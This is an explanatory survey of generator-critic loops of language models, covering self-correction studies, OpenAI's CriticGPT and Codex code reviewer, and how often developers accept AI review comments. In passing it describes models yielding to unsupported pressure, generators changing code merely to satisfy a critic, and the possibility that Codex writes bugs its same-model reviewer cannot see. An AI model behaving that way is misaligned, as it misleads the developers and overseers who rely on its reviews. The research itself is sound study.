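# Critique quality and acceptance in generator-critic systems of language models

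## How a generator-critic loop works and where it fails

In a generator-critic system, one language model (the generator) writes an answer, another (the critic) looks for flaws in it, and the generator revises the answer in response. The answer may be a program, a proof, a report or the solution to an exam question. A single model can play both roles under two different prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists this arrangement among 28 design patterns for software agents and summarizes it as generate, critique, revise.

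The critic's whole message is a critique, and each flaw it claims is an objection. An objection is valid if the flaw is real and invalid, or a false alarm, if it is not. The generator can use a valid objection to fix a mistake, but it may spoil something that was right in response to an invalid one. Whether the loop improves answers depends on how good the objections are and which of them the system acts on.

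### One pass through the loop

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the last n items of a list. The specification adds that n = 0 should give an empty list, and that a list with fewer than n items should come back whole. The generator drafts this:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

Python counts negative indices from the end of a list, so `items[-2:]` gives the last two items. The critic reads the task and the draft and raises two objections. The first is that the function returns the whole list when n is 0, which is valid because −0 is 0 and the slice therefore starts at the beginning. The second is that the function crashes when n is larger than the list's length. This is wrong, because Python slices don't crash when an index is out of range, and the draft returns the whole list as the specification requires.

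A filter, if the system has one, now decides which objections go forward. It can be another model or a fixed rule, such as an evidence rule that passes an objection only if it comes with something checkable. For the complaint about zero, the critic can supply the call `last_n([1, 2, 3], 0)`, which returns three items when the specification calls for none. Such an input is a witness, meaning that anyone can run it and see the failure. The complaint about crashing has no witness, since no larger n makes the draft crash, so the rule would block it.

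The next step is acceptance, the decision to act on an objection. Without a filter, the generator usually makes this decision itself as it revises. A generator that accepts every objection will handle the zero case, but it will also add a guard against the imaginary crash. That guard might return an empty list whenever n exceeds the length, which would break behaviour that worked before.

Even a valid objection does not guarantee a good repair. A generator might fix the zero case by changing the slice to `items[len(items) - n:]`. That gets n = 0 right, but on a three-item list with n = 5, the starting index becomes −2 and the function returns two items instead of three. The safe repair is to add a line that returns an empty list when n is 0.

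The loop repeats until it meets a stopping rule, commonly a fixed number of rounds, a verdict from the critic that nothing is left to fix, or a passing test suite. Huang and Zhou treat the loop that runs until the tests pass as a separate pattern because its exit depends on a deterministic check rather than a judgement of quality.

### Where the critique comes from

The simplest critic is the model that wrote the draft, but it has the same blind spots when it reviews its work. A model that overlooked the case of `n = 0` when it wrote `items[-n:]` may overlook it again. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a critique that shares the draft's misconception may lead to a revision that only rephrases the error. Part of the difficulty seems to come from how the prompt labels the text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models flagged an error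 more readily when the prompt presented the same claim as someone else's work. The experiments used about 30 tasks per setting, and models that already caught most errors gained little from the relabelling.

Another model has different blind spots, but it may also be worse at the task. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing the other's worked solution. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, because seeing Mistral's solutions led it to correct 32 wrong answers but change 114 right answers to wrong ones. The models exchanged worked solutions rather than critiques, but a critique from a weaker model carries the same risk of making a stronger model less accurate overall.

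Critics also differ in how often they raise false alarms. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), one DeepSeek model flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, and o3-mini none, though with 15 queries the differences were not statistically significant. Newer critics still reject correct answers. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 saw a problem and a proposed answer without the reasoning behind it, 21.6% of its high-confidence refutations were of correct answers. Developers can train a model specifically to critique, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT for code.

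A critic's verdicts also depend on what it has already seen. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of agents for open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted intermediate versions of the solution seven times, while a critic with no history rejected every one of them. Human referees later judged the solution incomplete. In the same run, a critic accepted a wrong proof on a second problem, a case of false consensus (agreement that the evidence does not support). On a third problem, it rejected at every stage a proof that the referees considered correct up to minor revisions.

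A tool, such as a test suite, a compiler or a search engine, gives the loop information that neither model had. Where one exists, it is the most dependable source of such information, but it only checks what someone has set it to check. A test suite for `last_n` with no test for n = 0 would pass the faulty draft.

### The first experiments

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of the loop. It used one model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and refinement. The feedback prompt instructed the model to name a particular phrase or line and propose a concrete change. Each refinement prompt included all earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop ran for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average.

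The gains were very uneven across tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points on maths word problems. The critic limited the gains in maths, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues also checked 35 failures in maths and code optimisation by hand. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in the other 6% the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

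A few months later, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added tools to the loop. The critic could search Google for factual questions and run a Python interpreter for maths. The paper also tested the same loop without tools. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search, but only to 55.2% without it. The interpreter made much less difference on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it.

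One result from Gou and colleagues shows that the loop can lower accuracy even with a tool. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the older model text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the interpreter. When they used the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, the same model reached 91.0%. Most of that ten-point gap must come from revisions that made right answers wrong.

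*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) made that damage central to the debate. Huang and colleagues tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. They traced several of the gains reported in earlier papers to the use of the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%.

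Huang and colleagues also criticized one of Self-Refine's tasks, in which the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly state that all of them were required, and the feedback step then supplied that instruction, so part of the apparent self-correction came from a clearer statement of the task. When Huang and colleagues put the instruction into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in one call, compared with the 67.0% Self-Refine had reached in seven. Adding the feedback loop to the improved prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

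They still recommended outside feedback wherever it is valid, and called code execution a perfect verifier for problems that clearly specify the intended behaviour, for example through unit tests.

### Four outcomes and their effect on accuracy

An objection is valid or invalid, and the system accepts it or rejects it.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objection | The generator tries to repair a real flaw and may succeed | The flaw stays in the draft |
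| Invalid objection | The generator changes something that was fine and may break it | The draft stays as it was |

Precision and recall describe the critic's side of this table. Precision is the share of raised objections that are valid, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic raises. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures something close to this by splitting a critique into the smallest statements that carry information on their own. Its precision is the share of those statements that are factual, and its recall is the share of statements in a reference critique that the tested critique also covers. GPT-4 writes the reference, so missing a flaw that GPT-4 also missed does not lower a critique's recall.

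Neither measure gives the effect on accuracy by itself, because that also depends on how many drafts were correct to begin with. Let a be the share of correct drafts. Of the remaining share, 1 − a, the critic raises a valid objection to a fraction r, the system accepts a fraction p of those objections, and the revision fixes the draft with probability c. Multiplying the four gives the share of all drafts that go from wrong to right. Correct drafts can go the other way. The critic raises a false alarm on a fraction f of them, the system accepts a fraction q of the false alarms, and the revision breaks the draft with probability h. The difference is the change in accuracy:

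(1 − a) · r · p · c − a · f · q · h

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 800 are right (a = 0.8) and 200 are wrong. The critic raises valid objections to 120 of the wrong drafts (r = 0.6) and false objections to 240 of the right ones (f = 0.3). The generator accepts 90% of each (p = q = 0.9), which is 108 valid objections and 216 false ones, and half of the resulting revisions change whether the draft is right (c = h = 0.5). The loop therefore repairs 54 drafts and breaks 108, and accuracy drops from 80.0% to 74.6%. The critic finds real flaws in wrong drafts at twice the rate it raises false objections to right ones, but accuracy still falls because there are four times as many right drafts.

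Suppose a filter in front of the generator passes 70% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones, so that 84 valid and 48 invalid objections get through. If the generator again accepts nine in ten, the loop repairs about 38 drafts and breaks about 22, a gain of about 1.6 points. Compared with the unfiltered loop, it repairs about 16 fewer drafts but also breaks about 86 fewer correct ones.

Setting the two terms equal gives the break-even point for any filter. The loop beats leaving the draft alone only if

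p / q > (a · f · h) / ((1 − a) · r · c)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 2, so the filter must pass valid objections at more than twice the rate of invalid ones. The filter in the example passes them at 3.5 times the rate. This ratio determines whether the loop gains or loses, but not by how much. A filter that passes 7% of valid objections and 2% of invalid ones has the same ratio but gains less than 0.2 points, because it rejects nearly all objections.

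The formula leaves out invalid objections to wrong drafts. These often waste a revision, but sometimes they prompt a useful one. In a third of the successes that Madaan and colleagues examined, the feedback was partly incorrect. The formula also assumes that each draft receives only one objection, but `last_n` received both a valid and an invalid one.

### How the terms behave in practice

Reitich simplifies this accounting by combining r · p · c into one correction rate and f · q · h into one corruption rate. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) similarly separates keeping right answers from repairing wrong ones. To break even, the correction rate must be a / (1 − a) times the corruption rate, where a is the starting accuracy. That factor is 3 at 75% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

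Reitich uses this to reinterpret Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-4. The model began with 191 right answers out of 200 and ended the first round with 183. These totals give only the net change, but since only nine answers were wrong at the start, the revision must have broken between 8 and 17 correct ones. Even if it broke only eight, GPT-4 would have had to repair eight of its nine errors to stay level. The drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could not repair its errors, because it had few to repair and many correct answers to lose.

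False alarms, in which a model flags a problem that does not exist, accounted for most of the errors introduced by self-correction in at least one direct count. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. False alarms made up 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong. Losses were largest on easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%), as expected if they grow with the number of correct drafts.

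The terms also change together, although the worked example holds them fixed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek model's other mistakes were more often in how it set up the problem. Slips are easy to fix on a second look, so c may fall as a rises. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that good responses are also harder to critique well. If both patterns hold generally, a better generator makes the critic's position worse in every respect.

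To repair a wrong answer, a model must recognize that it is wrong and then find the right one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) isolates the second step by telling models which of their answers to a four-choice test were wrong. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, so a correction rate shows skill only if it exceeds 33.3%. Some models corrected their answers much more often than others.

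Revision can break a correct answer even when nobody has objected to it. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included helper material from Mistral. Because every program was correct at the start, the experiment could detect only losses and does not show how the extra material might affect faulty programs. Generators also vary in how readily they give way. A generator shows unsupported yielding when it abandons a correct answer under pressure that brings no new information.

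More rounds compound the first round's net gain or loss. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy approaches the correction rate divided by the sum of both rates. In the example, accuracy would fall towards 67% in the unfiltered loop and rise towards 87.5% in the filtered one. Measured rates do not stay that constant. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found almost no further gain in information after the first revision, which is a reason to stop early.

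Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds as a general statement about models. Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in only 10 of 28 settings on GSM8K, but in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit self-critique step helped in most settings and that few right answers were lost. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often recover from errors planted in their working without mentioning those errors. Revision still makes some right answers wrong, though. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K but lost 19.1% of the answers it had right.

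Zhang also tried a gate, a small classifier that looks at the first answer and decides whether to revise it. The gate acts earlier than a filter on objections but, like the filter, can block helpful revisions along with harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that the gates were tested on unseen questions.

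Judging objections is a separate skill from raising them. Lan and colleagues had models score responses and other models' critiques, then compared both sets of scores with human scores. GPT-4-turbo's correlation with the human scores was 0.64 for responses and 0.63 for critiques. GPT-3.5-turbo's was 0.51 for responses but only 0.29 for critiques, even though it had a reference critique to work from.

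## OpenAI's code critics, from CriticGPT to a deployed reviewer

OpenAI has described two code critics in detail. CriticGPT, from June 2024, was a research model that helped paid contractors judge short programs written by ChatGPT. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comments on changes to whole codebases, and by October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. For both critics, the developers had to decide how many doubtful objections to let through in order to catch more real flaws.

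### Training on planted bugs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. If the raters overlook a bug, training rewards the buggy program. To help raters catch such bugs, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point them out, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT is no longer current, but the same trade-offs apply to later critics.

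CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. The quotes show which part each comment is about, but they are not evidence that the part is wrong. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quoted that check and commented that a similarly named directory would pass it, as `/safedir_old` would, and that symbolic links (entries that redirect to another location) could also defeat it. Both points are valid, but the function it recommended, `os.path.commonpath`, fixes only the first. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening the file only for reading, although the task required nothing more. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the seriousness of its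 other complaints.

Training a critic requires some way to tell good critiques from bad ones. Contractors struggle with this when a critique makes obscure claims, or when it misses a bug they don't know about either. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also gave the contractors access to a critic and told them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

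The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own bug description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem" (a hallucinated bug). The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

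The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to check. The raters agreed more often about whether a critique included a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse, although McAleese and colleagues measured this with GPT-4 as the rater. But planted bugs differ from the ones models produce naturally, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

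### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and recall. Their search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, lets the developer choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic.

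The search makes the critic keep looking for problems. It begins a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and adds the marker to each of them again to force another comment. Over four rounds this produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the candidate with the highest value of

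reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4 because some of them are doubtful. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. In the experiments, the four settings of the modifier produced critiques that averaged two to five comments. The standard version of CriticGPT used four.

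McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, and training a separate model with each setting to compare the results was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but they note that a critic's consistent biases could undermine this.

### Comparisons with human reviewers

The human reviewers in these experiments were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors, who did not know who wrote each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On bugs ChatGPT had produced itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons.

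CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to the difficulty of the bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries. They don't claim that the contractors represent the best human reviewers. The comparison on naturally occurring bugs may even favour people, because that test set contained only bugs that a human rater had already noticed.

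Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. This filtering reduced false claims while leaving the critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic outside its usual setting, on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater saw "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The critic therefore helped people find errors, but most of the problems it reported did not lead to a much lower rating.

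In the other experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests, without running either. Critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution.

### From short programs to whole repositories

CriticGPT worked on short, self-contained code and could not look at other files. The newer reviewer works on pull requests, which are changes that a developer submits for review before merging them into a shared codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained this reviewer as part of its Codex models. Trębacz also designed CriticGPT's search procedure.

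Earlier review tools usually received only the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes. Reviewing only the diff is fast, but it doesn't show how the change interacts with the rest of the code. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a one-line cleanup that renames an internal notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The new code compiles and the diff looks harmless, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer that can search the repository might find such dependencies, which raises recall.

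The same access can raise precision by letting the reviewer drop mistaken suspicions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who rejected an AI reviewer's warning about bad input because the check it asked for was already four lines above. Reading the surrounding file would have been enough to rule out that warning.

Running code also helps a reviewer both catch real problems and avoid false alarms. A suspected crash is much more credible if a test reproduces it, and the reviewer can drop the suspicion if the test covers that case and passes. Running the code can also expose failures that were not apparent from reading it. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 with repository access and code execution caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 with the diff alone. They gave the model both abilities together,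 so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

OpenAI has since built more checking into a related product, Codex Security, which looks for vulnerabilities and tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment before showing them to users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Codex Security Scanned 1.2 Million Commits and Found 10,561 High-Severity Issues* (2026). OpenAI says false positive rates fell by more than half in repeated scans of the same repositories, but it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

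Some of the knowledge a reviewer needs is not in the code. Since July 2026, teams have been able to give the Codex reviewer written rules about their repository, such as a warning not to rename certain notifications. In OpenAI's own test suite, reviewers with these rules made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. Srikanth adds that broad rules easily created noise, and that a few narrow rules that also stated the safe alternative worked better.

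### Training signals and deployed reviewers

Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a critic that serves as a training signal, but not in one whose comments developers read. During training, the generator may earn a reward for an error the critic misses, while a false alarm takes up nobody's time. The critic may also have extra information about the task, so it has less need to guess what the code should do.

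A deployed reviewer often has to infer the author's intentions from incomplete specifications and local conventions. False alarms interrupt developers, who will ignore or switch off a tool that raises too many. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall for more reliable comments, and it treats training the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

False alarms can also cause problems in training, because a generator that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may write overly cautious or stylised code. The argument for tolerating more of them is plausible, but Trębacz and colleagues do not report comparing different levels of sensitivity during training, the same experiment that McAleese and colleagues had found too expensive.

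### When a finding is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues express the deployed reviewer's goal as an expected value. A finding is worth showing if the following quantity is positive:

P(correct) · C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) · C_false_alarm

C_saved is the loss that the developer avoids if the finding is correct. C_verification is the effort of checking the finding, which the developer spends whether or not it is correct. C_false_alarm is the additional damage from an incorrect finding, such as a needless change or reduced trust.

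Write P for P(correct), so that P(incorrect) is 1 − P. The value is positive when

P · C_saved − C_verification − (1 − P) · C_false_alarm > 0

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

P · (C_saved + C_false_alarm) > C_verification + C_false_alarm

and the break-even probability is therefore

(C_verification + C_false_alarm) / (C_saved + C_false_alarm)

As an illustration, suppose that checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. The break-even probability then depends on how much time the developer would save by fixing the bug now:

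| Time saved if the finding is correct | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | about 21% |
| 600 minutes | about 2.5% |

If checking a finding takes five minutes, one that would save an hour is worth showing even if it is probably wrong, but one that would save five minutes saves no time overall even if it is certain to be right. This is why Trębacz and colleagues say that a correct comment can have negative value, for example when it points out a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

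Evidence that speeds up checking lowers the threshold. If a failing test cuts the checking time from five minutes to one, the break-even probability for the one-hour bug falls from 21% to about 16%. Slow checking raises the threshold. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) said that she had several times thought a comment on her code was wrong and realised only after studying it for an hour that it was right. If checking takes an hour and the bug would also take an hour to deal with, the finding has to be certain to be correct just to break even.

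The rule also assumes that developers act on correct findings. If they act on only 70% of them, flagging the one-hour bug saves 42 minutes on average, and the break-even probability rises to about 29%.

The formula is least convincing for very serious claims. Suppose a critic reports 100 findings, only three of them correct, and each correct finding saves 600 minutes. The findings save 1,800 minutes in total, while checking them takes 500 minutes and the false alarms waste another 970, so under the rule all 100 would be shown. But a developer who has just read dozens of false alarms may not read the next comment, so each false alarm does more harm as they accumulate. A critic that overstates severity, as CriticGPT sometimes did, would make this worse by inflating C_saved.

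P is also difficult to estimate. In her talk, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether a comment was correct when they did not maintain the code. She and her colleagues present the formula as a goal, not a calculation the reviewer performs for each comment. Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or anything in between.

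Showing fewer findings has another drawback, which the formula leaves out. Developers may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe and check it less carefully themselves. Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer in this way, though she did not yet consider it a major problem.

### How often developers act on comments

According to OpenAI's own figures from December 2025, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive, but this excludes comments that received no reaction.

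The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same errors. Trębacz and colleagues compared the acceptance rates on Codex-written and human-written code partly to check for this, and concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. The rates are weak evidence for that conclusion because they cover only the comments the reviewer made. If Codex learned to write bugs that its reviewer could not detect, the reviewer would not comment on them, and the acceptance rate could stay the same.

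The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret because the reviewer may raise different kinds of objection depending on who wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that suggestions to restructure code made up 35.0% of the comments CodeRabbit, another automated reviewer, left on pull requests by Claude Code, but 10.5% of those it left on pull requests by Copilot. Developers may accept some kinds of suggestion more readily than others, whether or not they are valid.

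A test on known bugs gives more direct evidence of a difference. Trębacz and colleagues took issues that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's codebase and varied how much computation the reviewer could use to find them again. The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the computation that the generator had used. But it consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the computation was reduced. This is consistent with the reviewer and Codex sharing blind spots, though the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test could not include bugs that nobody had noticed.

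Independent figures from 2026 are broadly similar for Codex, but they measure a different outcome: whether someone marked the discussion of a comment as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub. The resolved share was 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for Copilot. However, 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18.1% of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Codex's lower rate therefore does not show that its objections were less often valid.

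CodeRabbit had a lower acceptance rate in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026). Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews and rejected 56.3%, while the remaining 7.3% started a discussion. They rejected 35.8% of its comments about functional defects as invalid. The study counted a comment as accepted if it led to a code change or a new issue ticket, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's or with those of Cynthia and colleagues.

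### Why a code change does not prove an objection valid

An acceptance rate mixes the quality of the objections with the judgement of the people who receive them. If v is the share of comments that are valid, and developers accept a fraction p of valid comments and q of invalid ones, then

acceptance rate = v · p + (1 − v) · q

OpenAI's acceptance rate of 52.7% is not enough to determine what share of the comments were valid. If developers accept 70% of valid comments and 20% of invalid ones, that rate would mean that about 65% of the comments were valid. If they accept 90% of valid comments and 30% of invalid ones, it would mean that only about 38% were valid.

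Linux developers have debated the consequences of accepting invalid comments. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a system that reviews proposed kernel changes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, questioned the common assumption that developers fix real bugs and ignore false alarms. If a reviewer catches half of the bugs but its convincing false alarms lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse, even though every one of those harmful changes raises the acceptance rate.

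Other readers described their own experience with Sashiko. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, thought the worry was overblown and had never seen the system firmly call something a bug and be wrong. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, said it had correctly found a problem in his code but had also misled him with confusing solutions. These anecdotes do not show how often developers accept bad advice.

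A change can also be useful without fixing a flaw. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) wrote that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in a set of his patches. Some were small bugs, but others were places that needed better code comments.

Convenience also affects acceptance. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that did not. The difference remained when they accounted for the comments' length, clarity and relevance. Most of the data came from Copilot, however. A ready-made change takes less effort to apply, which may raise acceptance even when the objection is wrong.

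Sometimes the author is another model. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a workflow in which Codex responds to feedback on its own pull requests and revises them until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. In such a loop, the generator may change code merely to comply, since it has to satisfy the critic before it can finish. Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex often helped authors make the changes behind the 52.7% figure, but do not say how often a person first checked that the objection was valid.

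The absence of a change is just as ambiguous. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 unresolved comments that developers had replied to. Developers had accepted 114 of these without marking them as resolved and had postponed the work on another 25. They rejected 67 as incorrect and 112 because the code was deliberately written that way. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so the reasons for ignoring them remain unknown.

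Counting the bugs that appear after a change is merged would come closer to measuring whether a reviewer improves the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed fixes, but they give no number. Sashiko's developers tested it on kernel patches that had later needed fixes, and Paf says it caught about half of the bugs in them. That test measures recall on bugs that human reviewers missed, but not how many new bugs developers introduce by following bad advice.

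## Critics trained on the revisions they cause

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rate highly. A highly rated critique can still be of little use to a generator, for instance if it analyses a problem at length but never proposes a repair. Developers can instead reward a critic when the revision it causes is better than the draft. This ties the reward to improving the generator's output, but the reward then also depends on the generator, which may fail to carry out a good critique or may improve its draft without needing one.

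### Comparing revisions with drafts

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this idea Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator revises the draft five times under each one. A judge model compares each revision with the draft twice, once in each order, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. The critique's utility (CU) is its average score over the ten comparisons. For example, a critique with seven wins, two ties and one loss has a utility of 0.8.

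Training then makes high-utility critiques more likely. If the original critic writes critique c with probability p(c), the trained critic should write it with a probability proportional to

p(c) · exp(CU(c) / β)

The constant β controls how strongly utility counts, and Yu and colleagues set it to 0.1. A critique with a utility of 0.9 therefore gains a factor of e⁴, about 55, over one with a utility of 0.5.

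For comparison, they had the same judge choose the better of two critiques without looking at any revision, and trained other critics on those choices. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, average utility on new tasks (multiplied by 100) was 75.8 before training, 72.9 after training on preferences between critiques, and 84.3 after RCO. The generators scored 72.6 when they revised without a critique, so the preference-trained critic barely helped. On GSM8K, the generators' accuracy rose from 42.1% to 60.8% with the preference-trained critic and to 71.0% with the RCO critic.

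Preference-trained critics wrote richer analyses than RCO critics but made vaguer suggestions, and they sometimes misjudged what they were supposed to criticize. One critiqued a news article instead of its summary. Another told the generator to cite academic studies, which led the generator to hallucinate. RCO critics wrote more concisely and proposed steps that the generator could carry out.

Judgments by three human evaluators confirmed that a preferred critique does not always lead to a preferred revision. On question answering, they preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques to RCO's (40.0% to 32.5%, the rest ties), but they preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques (47.5% to 37.5%). With only 40 answers per task, these gaps are uncertain. Any two evaluators agreed on 73.5% to 79.5% of the revision comparisons but only 58.5% to 63% of the critique comparisons, which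 is a practical reason to judge revisions rather than critiques.

### When the reward is a correct answer

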